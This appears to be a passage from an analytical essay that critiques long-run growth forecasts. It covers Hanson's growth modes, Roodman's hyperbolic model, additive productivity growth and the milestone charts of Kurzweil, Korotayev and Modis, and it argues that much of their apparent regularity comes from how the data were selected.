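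Here *t* is time, each *T* is a mode's doubling time, and each *c* sets the mode's initial size. All the modes exist from the beginning, but a fast one starts out far too small to notice and later overtakes the slower ones. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. He also listed the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although it wasn't part of the fitted curve.

| Mode (sum model) | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speedup over previous mode, in doublings | Doublings of output while dominant |
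|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16, of brain size |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

A speedup of one doubling means growing twice as fast, so 7.2 doublings is a factor of about 147.

Hanson found the unnamed mode hard to interpret. He suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt, and the extra term smooths it out. His second model replaces the sum with a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

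C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The power *a* controls how quickly one mode gives way to another. When *a* is 1, the formula is the ordinary sum. With a large *a*, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is bigger, while with an *a* near zero the change takes a long time. To combine three modes, Hanson applied the formula twice, first to hunting and farming and then to the result and industry.

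| Mode (CES model) | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speedup over previous mode, in doublings | Doublings of output while dominant | Power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16, of brain size | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

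The high power for farming fits the idea that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor. The low power for industry fits the idea that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

The low power also makes the industrial transition so slow that industry does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020. The fitted curve was therefore still approaching the doubling time of 6.3 years, a speed nobody had observed. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

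The two models fit the data almost equally well. The average error is 1.8 percent for the sum and 1.7 percent for the CES version, and both have the same number of adjustable parameters. Hanson prefers the CES version.

### How the model decides the forecast

Hanson based his forecast on the assumption that the next speedup would be like one of the earlier ones. In the CES model, the three past speedups are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings, which give a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The sum model's four speedups give 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. When he announced his results in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The estimate of about two weeks came later, with the change of formula.

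The agreement among the CES speedups looks impressive, but there are only three of them. A standard way to allow for this is a 95 percent prediction interval. If *n* past values have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the interval for the next value is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for *s* being only an estimate. The value of *t* is about 2 with many values, 4.3 with three, and 12.7 with two.

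| Speedups used, in doublings | Mean | 95% interval for the next speedup | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 7.5 | 5.6 to 9.3 | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| CES model with the observed 15-year doubling time for industry: 7.3, 7.9, 5.9 | 7.0 | 1.9 to 12.1 | 1 day to 4 years |
| CES model without brain size: 7.9, 7.2 | 7.6 | −0.2 to 15.3 | 85 minutes to 7 years |
| Sum model: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 5.3 | −5.0 to 15.5 | 3 hours to 480 years |

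Because a negative speedup is a slowdown, the sum model's interval runs from an economy that grows about thirty times more slowly than today's to one that doubles within a few hours.

Even these intervals overstate how precisely the data can predict the next speedup. They assume that the speedups are independent draws from a single bell-shaped distribution, that Hanson measured them without error, that he divided history into the right modes, and that another transition will happen. Three values are too few to check the shape of the distribution.

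The speedups aren't independent either. The doubling time of the hunting era is used twice, as the faster speed after brain growth and as the slower speed before farming, so any error in it raises one speedup and lowers the other. The evidence about early populations is poor enough that hunting populations could have grown in a tenth of the time, beginning around 200,000 BC. The three CES speedups would then be 10.6, 4.6 and 7.2, and nobody would infer from them that transitions multiply speed by a similar factor.

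Their average would still be 7.5, because it depends only on the first speed, the last speed and the number of transitions. Going from a doubling time of 34 million years to one of 6.3 years takes 22.4 halvings, whatever happens in between, and dividing that by three transitions gives 7.5. The number of transitions depends on how finely the analyst divides the past. If Hanson had found six between the same two speeds, the average would have been 3.7 and the forecast a doubling time of about six months.

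The first speed is a rate of brain growth, not economic growth. Hanson took it from fossil evidence that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and that brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these make the largest brains double every 34 million years. He acknowledged that brain growth isn't directly comparable with growth in output, but included it because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. That is a reason to think brains mattered, but we still don't know how much output a doubling of brain size is worth, so the factor of about 150 between the brain era and the hunting era has no clear meaning. Without it, only two numbers remain as evidence for a constant factor.

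### Checks against the record

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output in his series grew by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000. The sum model forecast a factor of 35. The CES model forecast only 22, mainly because it had industry taking over in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and Hanson concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the timing.

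This tests whether the models can continue a change already in the data, because the industrial speedup was well under way by 1900. A test of the size claim would instead forecast the third speedup using only the two known in 1700. Those two, at 7.3 and 7.9 doublings, give an interval of 1 to 14.2 doublings. The industrial speedup falls well inside that interval, but so would almost anything short of stagnation.

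Both models can also be checked against growth since the paper. Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's published CES parameters imply growth by a factor of about 2.7, or 2.4 after removing De Long's allowance for better goods. The sum model implies factors of about 2.4 and 2.1, respectively. So the CES model, which gave the precise two-week forecast, did worse than the sum model on the first two decades of the twenty-first century, as it had on the twentieth.

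Estimates of timing have done even worse. Hanson estimated when the next transition would come by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did. The sum model gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, and the CES model gave 1976 and 1996. Three of these five dates had already passed without a new mode when Hanson wrote the paper. Comparing industry with the era of brain growth gave later dates, 2162 and 2072. When he counted the doublings of each mode separately instead of the doublings of total output, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. With so many ways of counting, at least one estimated date will nearly always be in the future.

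When Hanson later returned to the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias, one commenter wondered how independent the output estimates were of the exponential curves Hanson had fitted to them. Another hoped he would announce future tests before seeing the data. The second complaint applies to any attempt to confirm a law from the same few transitions that suggested it.

### The 2008 version

Hanson restated the argument for a wider audience, with simpler figures, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008. Hunting populations doubled about every quarter of a million years, farming populations every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Farming was about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. If the next transition brought a similar speedup, he wrote, the economy would soon double every week to every month.

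His arithmetic doesn't quite match. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of three weeks and three months. Starting from the CES model's 6.3 years, which the article does not mention, gives a range close to his shorter one.

The number of precedents also depends on which eras one counts. Hanson was fairly confident of two transitions, to farming and to industry. He more tentatively suggested two earlier ones, if one counts an era of brain growth and, before it, an era of the universe's growth. A new transition would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". Including the universe adds a third quantity to brains and output, which makes them even harder to compare.

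He observed that output had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so a transition seemed overdue. This assumes that modes tend to end after a certain number of doublings. An alternative is to assume that a mode is equally likely to end in any doubling, and to start with no idea how likely that is. Two completed modes of about nine and eight doublings, and one of ten that is still going, then give a 14 percent chance that the current mode ends within its next two doublings. The median wait is eleven doublings, or more than 160 years at the current pace. Both assumptions fit the record, but the transition dates they imply differ by more than a century.

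Hanson knew that the evidence was thin. He wrote that we would be fools to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it was also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, but regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

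Hanson's defence works against people who assume that today's growth rate must last. The economy has sped up by a large factor at least once and probably twice, so another large speedup is possible. The defence gives less support to the estimate of how large it would be, because a forecaster can take the pattern seriously and still conclude that it supports anything from a modest acceleration to an absurd one.

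### Smooth acceleration without transitions

All of this presupposes that there were separate modes. The main alternative is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises along with the size of the economy, so fast that the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman writes the basic relation as

growth rate = s · yᴮ

where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. If *B* is above zero, each doubling is shorter. At *B* = 0.55, the value that Roodman prefers, each one takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Because the doublings shrink in this way, infinitely many of them fit into a little over three times the length of the current one.

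Hyperbolas have a poor forecasting record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his own data, and the curve had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. His exponential models fit much better, but they had eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a hyperbola of Roodman's form, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit.

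Roodman made the comparison fairer by adding randomness to the model. In his version, random shocks disturb growth at every moment, and each shock affects all later growth, so an epidemic might delay an invention by centuries. When he fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, most of the actual figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. On a logarithmic chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small fluctuations around a line. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

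Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He also shows that a similar model ends in collapse if growth uses up natural resources. The median date for infinite output was 2031 when he used data only through 2000, and 2047 when he included data through 2019.

He also reports where the model fails. Output was higher than the model predicts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the prediction. Independent random shocks don't produce departures that run in the same direction for decades. These departures are roughly what one would expect from a distinct industrial transition followed by steadier growth.

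If growth has accelerated smoothly, there are no transitions to count and no typical factor to estimate. Yet the two readings agree about the broad outlook. Roodman notes that Hanson's modes would also end in a singularity if further transitions followed, each coming sooner and faster. Forecasters therefore need to settle the dispute if they want to estimate the size of the next step, but not if they only want to know whether growth might speed up dramatically.

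### Whether the data can tell the difference

Ben Garfinkel challenged the smooth version in a 2020 critique, which Karnofsky cites as part of a continuing debate. Garfinkel argued that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up between the arrival of farming and the run-up to industrialization. When he fitted a relation like Roodman's to population figures ending in 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means plain exponential growth, and many values that would send the curve to infinity. He did not put much weight on the result, since bad data can hide a real acceleration as easily as they can produce a false one.

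Whether growth accelerated during the farming era depends on a guess about ancient population that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose that population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, Hanson's four million people in 10,000 BC would have multiplied about 13,000-fold by AD 1, to some 50 billion, so growth must have accelerated. But suppose that population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500. At that rate, the four million would have multiplied a hundredfold by AD 1, to 400 million, which is not absurd, so growth need not have accelerated.

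Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's critique tested whether growth is directly proportional to size (*B* = 1), when any *B* above zero is enough for an explosion. He also complained that people compare these theories without specifying what kind of random error each allows, which leaves no exact way to say that one fits better than another. But on his main question, whether the revolutions could be mere noise around a smooth trend, he conceded that within his model they could not. Fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. That result is only mildly surprising alone, but it is consistent with the model's later run of errors.

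Other kinds of evidence also favor discrete phases. The move from farming to industry brought many changes together within a few centuries, including city life, smaller families, mass education and new forms of government. Britain and the Netherlands industrialized first, whereas China and India should have if growth depended simply on the number of people. Industrialization then spread slowly from country to country, as one would expect of a new way of running an economy.

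But the change looks less sudden in Britain. In one reconstruction, British output grew about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, and about 2 percent a year from then to the early twentieth century. At 0.6 percent a year, output doubles in about 115 years, nearly eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode, and Britain reached that rate centuries before the steam engine had much effect. Either the transition had begun by the fifteenth century, or growth was accelerating without a transition.

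The word "phase" can also mislead. Water freezes and boils because of the same underlying physics, so someone who has seen both changes has reason to look for others. Farming and industry may share no comparable cause. If historians called them periods, few people would expect a third of similar size, let alone a seventh. Two transitions are not enough to measure a trend. The usual reply is that every long-range forecast needs some model, and that assuming steady growth forever is also an extrapolation. That is true, but it shows only that steady growth deserves no special trust.

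### Productivity that grows by addition

A recent line of work questions something that Hanson's modes take for granted, which is that the modern economy has a steady doubling time. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, study total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by the amount of labor and capital in use. It serves as a rough measure of technology. Since the 1950s most economists have assumed that it grows exponentially, by a steady percentage each year. Jones and his coauthors find that it grows by a steady amount:

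exponential: log A(t + τ) = log A(t) + gτ + noise

additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ + noise

If we set American productivity in 1947 to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. At first that was growth of 2.5 percent a year. After forty years the level had doubled, so the same yearly gain was only about 1.25 percent.

To compare the two models, the three economists used each to forecast productivity ten years ahead, repeatedly, with American data from 1890 to 2022. They began with nine-to-one odds in favor of the exponential model. By the end, the weight on the additive model was close to one, and its average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model. The additive model also did better in nearly all of the 23 countries they examined.

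Their result does not contradict Hanson outright, because he modeled total output, which also grows when there are more people and machines, and productivity gains encourage investment. But if technology advances by equal amounts each year, its doubling time lengthens as the level rises, so the industrial era has no constant one to compare with the next era's.

Productivity growth has still sped up over the long run because the yearly gain has increased. For the United States, Jones and colleagues find a break around 1930, after which the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07, with productivity set at 1 in 1890. For the most advanced economies together, they find three periods of steady gains, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 to today. In an earlier version, from 2022, Philippon placed the first change in the late 1600s. In a later version, from 2026, Jones and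 colleagues describe American productivity growth slightly more cautiously, as "conditionally additive".

This work also describes history as a series of steps, but they differ from Hanson's. The break around 1930 multiplied the yearly gain by about three and a half, while Hanson's transitions multiplied growth rates by 60 or more. His preferred model has no transition near 1930. Which events count as transitions, and how large they were, depends on whether one tracks output or productivity and whether one expects growth by a steady percentage or by a steady amount.

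The same study shows how much data it takes to choose between such models. When the three economists ran their comparison on only the annual American figures for 1909 to 1949 that the growth theorist Robert Solow had, the odds between the models hardly changed, because the break around 1930 made the two models look alike. Hanson's series has 54 points for two million years, with at least two breaks and far larger errors.

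The additive model does not yet offer a replacement forecast. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that the model does not specify how often breaks come or how large they are, which matters most over the long run. Philippon has suggested treating breaks as random, with a probability of about 0.5 to 1 percent in any year. That implies an average wait of one to two centuries but does not estimate how much faster productivity would grow afterwards.

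## Why milestone charts look like a law

Five cases or three speedups are too few to establish a law. Several writers have compiled longer lists of two dozen or so milestones, running from the first stars or the first cells to the internet. When they chart the dates, the points fall almost exactly on a line. But almost any list that has fewer entries the further back it goes will produce such a line, so having 27 points and a nearly perfect fit gives a writer a much smaller advantage over Yudkowsky or Hanson than it seems to.

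### Kurzweil's chart and Korotayev's equation

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published the best-known charts of this kind in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. For each milestone, he plotted the time to the next milestone against its lookback time, meaning how long before the present it happened. Both axes were logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the value by ten, so he could put the origin of life and the invention of the transistor on the same chart. The points run in a nearly straight line down towards the present.

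For one version, Kurzweil took his dates from the forecaster Theodore Modis. Five of the 27 milestones show the pattern:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Wait as a share of lookback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 61% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
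| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, worked out the equation behind the line. Andrey Korotayev, a researcher at HSE University in Moscow, first turned each wait into a rate, so that a wait of 100 years became 0.01 milestones per year. He then searched for the curve and the end date that fitted best:

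rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here *t* is the calendar year. The curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. It gives about one milestone per thousand years at 2,000 years before that date, and about one per century at 200 years before. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. An exponential curve, which is how Kurzweil had described the pattern, fits the same points far worse, with an R² of 0.28 according to Korotayev (2017).

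Korotayev repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had named 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The best-fitting curve was almost the same, with a constant of 1.886, an end date of 2027 and an R² of 0.999. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists, including their dates and their choice of events, until he saw how closely the two equations agreed. He then concluded that simple mathematical regularities govern the growth of complexity on Earth over four billion years.

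### What the equation measures

Suppose that each milestone on a list lies *r* times as far back as the next one. A milestone with lookback time *L* is then followed by one with lookback time *L/r*, and the wait between them is *L* − *L/r*. The rate is one divided by the wait:

rate = 1 / (L − L/r) = [r / (r − 1)] × 1/L

If each milestone lies *r* times as far before a fixed date as its successor, the rate of milestones is *r*/(*r* − 1) divided by *L*, the time remaining until that date. This is a perfect hyperbola for any *r* above 1. In Korotayev's equation, *L* is 2029 − *t* and *r*/(*r* − 1) is 2.054, so *r* is about 1.95. The equation therefore means that each milestone lies about twice as far before 2029 as its successor.

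The derivation places each rate at the date of the milestone that opens the interval, as Korotayev does. He mentions a calculation by Alexey Fomin in which plotting each rate at the middle of its interval brings the constant closer to 1. The formula also gives a constant closer to 1 for a midpoint plot, about 1.1 with the ratio of 2.67 that Panov gave for his own list. The 2 in the numerator of Korotayev's equation is therefore partly a result of where he plotted the points.

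The constant also depends on how selective the compiler was. One milestone per doubling of lookback time gives 2, two per doubling give 3.4, and one per tenfold increase gives 1.1. Modis and Panov chose similar numbers of milestones for similar stretches of time, with 26 intervals in ten billion years for Modis and 19 in four billion for Panov. This helps explain why their constants are so similar, which impressed Korotayev.

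The end date depends almost entirely on the last few entries. Moving the end date by 30 years changes the lookback time of agriculture by 0.3 percent and that of the origin of life by almost nothing. If each interval between milestones is half the previous one, the time from the last milestone to the point where the curve reaches infinity equals the interval between the last two milestones. Modis dated his last two milestones to about 1950 and 1995, which would put the end at 2040, close to the 2029 that Korotayev got by fitting the whole list. Anyone whose last two milestones are recent will get an end date close to their own time.

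The exact year isn't robust either. Panov got 2004 from his own list of events, while Korotayev used a different method on the same list and got 2027. When Korotayev used human history alone, he got 2064.

### Why the fit is so close

Modis's list is fairly irregular, even though an R² of 0.999 suggests hardly any scatter. The first mammals appeared only 1.5 times as long ago as the first flowering plants, while the first stone tools appeared four times as long ago as *Homo sapiens*. A typical wait differs from the fitted curve by about 20 percent. The R² stays high because the plotted lookback times span eight powers of ten, and a 20 percent error is tiny on that scale.

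The wait for the next milestone can never be longer than the lookback time, so no point can lie above the diagonal of Kurzweil's chart. A point can lie far below the diagonal only if two milestones nearly coincide. Scattering 27 events at random along a logarithmic timeline as long as Modis's would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

The real lists are more regular than that, but the way people compile them would tend to make them regular. When several notable events fall close together, a compiler usually merges them. One of Modis's milestones combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Another, which he dates to 430 million years ago, runs from the Cambrian explosion of animal life to the first trees and reptiles. Panov dates the Cambrian explosion alone to between 510 and 590 million years ago. Merging removes the very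 short waits between events, which would stray furthest from the line.

A list of milestones spread evenly over ordinary time would not produce a hyperbola. The waits between milestones would be about as long in the distant past as they are today, and the line would disappear. The charts therefore show that the listed milestones become sparser further back in time, but not whether this is because less happened then or because people list a smaller share of what happened.

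A close fit can't settle that question. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, fitted a mirror-image hyperbola to phase transitions after the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. In this curve, the rate of transitions is inversely proportional to the time since the Big Bang. The spacing has a good physical explanation, because the universe cooled more and more slowly as it expanded. Korotayev sees a "perfect symmetry" between this curve and the accelerating one. But an even better fit for a process with a known cause is not evidence about what caused the accelerating pattern.

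### Equal space for each doubling

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up a similar list and then gave a reason to distrust it. He measured history in lifetimes of 80 years, counting back from 2040. He placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128 and writing 64. The list continues down to personal computers and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. Each entry lies exactly twice as far back as the next, so the formula above gives a rate of 2/(2040 − *t*), which is very close to Korotayev's equation.

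Schmidhuber claims that the dates are off by not much more than 10 percent, but some entries cover several centuries. The one at eight lifetimes, which would be the year 1400, includes the Mongol Empire of the thirteenth century, the Reformation of the sixteenth and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. With entries this broad, it is easy to find something important near each required date.

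He also warns readers about his own motives. He was born in 1963, would like to see history converge, and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040. He adds that the historians Kurzweil cites are all contemporary and could share a similar bias.

To show how the bias might work, he imagines a historian in 1525. Printing with movable type had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the next would be 12 years, then 6, then 3, shrinking to zero around 1540. That didn't happen, and most people today would list the sixteenth century as a single milestone, if they listed it at all.

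Schmidhuber suspects that people and societies give about the same amount of memory to each doubling of lookback time. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second period is twice as long. If each doubling gets the same number of milestones, the ratio between the ages of neighboring milestones stays roughly constant, which is enough to produce a hyperbola. A chart drawn in 1525, in 1900 or today would show the same acceleration, pointing each time to the near future.

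One could test this with lists that people made in earlier centuries. If the spacing is a fact about history, a list from 1800 should point to roughly the same end date as a modern one. When we cut Modis's list off at the Industrial Revolution, its last interval is 314 years, and a ratio of 2 gives an end date around 2089. But a historian in 1800 would probably have added several milestones within those 314 years, such as the discovery of America, the Reformation and Newton's physics. The intervals would have been shorter, and the end date much closer to 1800.

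Korotayev mentions an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams, who calculated in 1909 when the acceleration of human history would reach its limit. One version of his calculation gave 1921, only twelve years later, as Schmidhuber's explanation would lead us to expect. The other gave 2025, which is close to the modern dates and doesn't fit the explanation. Two conflicting results from one historian are too little evidence to tell whether the explanation is right.

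The geological timescale probably biases milestone lists toward recent events, as human memory does. Panov took several of his milestones from its boundaries, including the starts of the Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras and of the Neogene and Quaternary periods. Geologists divide recent time more finely, partly because younger rocks are more plentiful and better preserved. A compiler who consults geologists instead of relying on memory can therefore still end up with fewer milestones from the distant past.

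### Korotayev's reply

Korotayev (2020) addresses this objection in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* using the Weber–Fechner law, according to which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. If people perceive the past in the same way, equal ratios of lookback time will feel like equal distances. He accepts that this effect can produce hyperbolic series, but concludes that the Modis and Panov series are hyperbolic mainly because evolution on Earth really did accelerate in this way. Harper (2020) found the case convincing in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book that contains Korotayev's chapter.

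One of the two main grounds Korotayev's papers offer for taking the pattern seriously is that Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew what the other was doing. They had no sources in common. Modis used Western works published in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works or Russian translations. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis names ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between the two sets really weak.

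This rules out copying but not a shared habit. If people generally give equal space to each doubling of lookback time, two compilers who have never met will choose different events but space them in the same way. They will also do so if evolution really accelerated. The agreement is about equally likely under both explanations, so it does little to favor one over the other.

The mismatch between the events makes it hard to treat the milestones as definite transitions. If history contained a particular sequence of transitions, two careful compilers should mostly have found the same ones. Korotayev could reply that each compiler sampled a much larger stream of notable events, and that any fair sample of an accelerating stream would show the acceleration. But then the individual milestones have no special status, and we can't infer how many transitions there have been from the number of milestones.

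New lists are unlikely to be as independent. *Human Evolution in the Complexity Growth Perspective* (Korotayev, 2026) proposes a new division of human evolution, based on the most recent data, with boundaries at jumps in complexity. This division may well be better than the old ones, but Korotayev had already been publishing the curve for years, so even a perfect match with it would be weaker evidence than the match between Modis and Panov.

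### The population record

The other reason milestone charts look like a law is their resemblance to world population growth. Von Foerster's 1960 population curve, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, has nearly the same form and end date as the milestone curves. Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of milestones during human history. For a separate list of technological milestones only, the correlation is 0.992.

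He has a plausible mechanism for these figures. The economist Michael Kremer argued that each person has some chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions, which then support a still larger population. Major breakthroughs would then arrive at a rate proportional to the number of people. Fomin found that population grew about 2.8-fold from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, and that the intervals between revolutions shrank by a similar factor.

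However, these results would appear even if the spacing of the milestones came entirely from the person who compiled the list. Suppose population is proportional to 1/(2027 − *t*), and someone lists milestones that are each *r* times closer to 2027 than the last. Population will then grow *r*-fold between consecutive milestones, whatever the milestones are. The milestone rate will also be proportional to population, because both are proportional to 1/(2027 − *t*). Schmidhuber's list of halving intervals, which he suspects is an artifact, would have a correlation of more than 0.99 with von Foerster's curve.

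The shared end date is also weak evidence for a law. Korotayev writes that he would not take such similar dates too seriously, because they involve a great deal of coincidence.

Population is still better evidence of acceleration than any milestone chart. Estimates for the distant past are poor, but counting people doesn't require judging which ones were important, as choosing milestones does with events. Human numbers almost certainly grew much faster in the twentieth century than in antiquity. That supports the order claim for recent human history, but a smooth curve like this one doesn't support the size claim.

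Human population also cannot explain the older part of the charts, because the same curve passes through the appearance of the first flowers, when there were no people to invent anything. Either some other process happened to follow the same curve towards the same end date, or the compilers created the spacing through their choice of milestones. Korotayev points to his earlier work, which found hyperbolic patterns in biological evolution as well. But Harper reports that S. Malkov, another contributor to the 2020 book, concluded that biological and social systems may grow in the same way without having the same end date.

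Population also fell below the curve long before 2026. With the constants Korotayev uses, the formula gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the true figure. For 2025 it gives about 108 billion, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion. Growth began to fall behind the hyperbola in the early 1970s as families became smaller. Even the number of people added each year has been falling since 1989, according to *Law of hyperbolic growth of the human population*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The date when von Foerster's formula reaches infinity has now passed, and the most common forecasts have population levelling off or declining.

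The milestone charts couldn't have shown this change. Both lists end in the 1990s, but nobody can calculate the rate at a milestone until the next one has happened. The last rate Korotayev could plot for either list is therefore for 1950, two decades before population left the curve.

### Modis's fourteen milestones

Modis has reached a very different conclusion from Kurzweil's. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) assembled 128 milestones in human history, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. He drew on the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one he had drawn up with a colleague, and one from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A few other scientists suggested additions. He hoped that combining so many opinions would offset their individual biases, but combining them can't remove a bias that all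 the contributors share. ChatGPT probably shares it too, because it learned history from human writing.

Modis sorted 128 milestones into time bins that become geometrically wider towards the past, then treated each cluster as a single milestone, which left a series of 14. This step favors the regular spacing he went on to analyze, because the bins merge prehistoric events that are thousands of years apart but separate twentieth-century events that are only decades apart. The Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution and modern physics each get their own milestone partly because the bins are narrow enough to separate them.

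Next, he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 14 are equally important, which gives

complexity added = constant / time until the next milestone

Apart from the constant, this is the same as Korotayev's rate. Under the assumption, milestones that come close together must have added a lot of complexity. If recent milestones are on the list mainly because they are recent, they are less important than the older ones, and Modis's figures for them are too high.

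He fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results, using each milestone's number in place of its date. Until the Renaissance, each milestone adds about 2.2 times as much complexity as the one before, which matches the familiar near-halving of the waits between milestones. Growth then slows, and the curve peaks between milestone 13 (the internet and the human genome) and milestone 14 (AI, which he dates to 2023). On this curve, the next comparable milestone would come between 2050 and 2052, and the one after it between 2085 and 2092.

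The predicted decline comes from the choice of a bell-shaped curve, since none of the data lie beyond the peak. The last value Modis could measure, for milestone 13, is also the highest. If the waits kept shrinking by a factor of 2.2, the next milestone would arrive around 2036. The slower growth since the Renaissance is some evidence of a bend, but it is based on only a handful of intervals.

Modis's forecast has already missed once. An earlier version of his method predicted a milestone for about 2033, with AI as a possible candidate. By his own dating, AI arrived ten years early, so the wait was shorter than a slowdown would have made it. He moved the peak slightly later and regards the new results as largely compatible with the old ones. In 2025, as in 2002, he thought complexity was close to its maximum.

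In a 2012 passage that he reprints, he also asks whether the crowding might be "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that the fading of older events from memory would by itself explain the exponential pattern.

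Modis now gives two answers to this doubt. If one selects only the most important milestones, they should remain important over time. And his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. He may well be right that nothing is missing from the last five centuries, but the worry about Facebook was that compilers include too much from the present, and remembering the Renaissance well doesn't prevent that. He notes that people recognized the importance of the internet and AI at once, but they can't yet compare either with what will come later.

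### One curve, several futures

People who accept the charts disagree about what they mean:

| Compiler or analyst | Year of the work | Date when the curve ends or turns | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 | Slowdown after that date |
| Modis | 2002 | About 2000 | Decline |
| Panov | 2003 | 2004 | Slowdown |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045, a date he did not calculate from the charts | Explosive technological change |
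| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 | Convergence, if the pattern is real |
| Korotayev | 2018 | 2027 and 2029 | Slowdown |
| Modis | 2025 | The 2020s | Decline |

Kurzweil and Korotayev both used Modis's dates, but Modis himself expected neither Kurzweil's explosion nor the infinite rate in Korotayev's equation, so the differences don't come from the data. A hyperbola can't continue past its end date, so any prediction of what happens then has to rest on something besides the curve. Kurzweil relied on his expectations about computers, while Korotayev used the analogy with population and read the end date as an inflection point after which evolution would gradually slow down.

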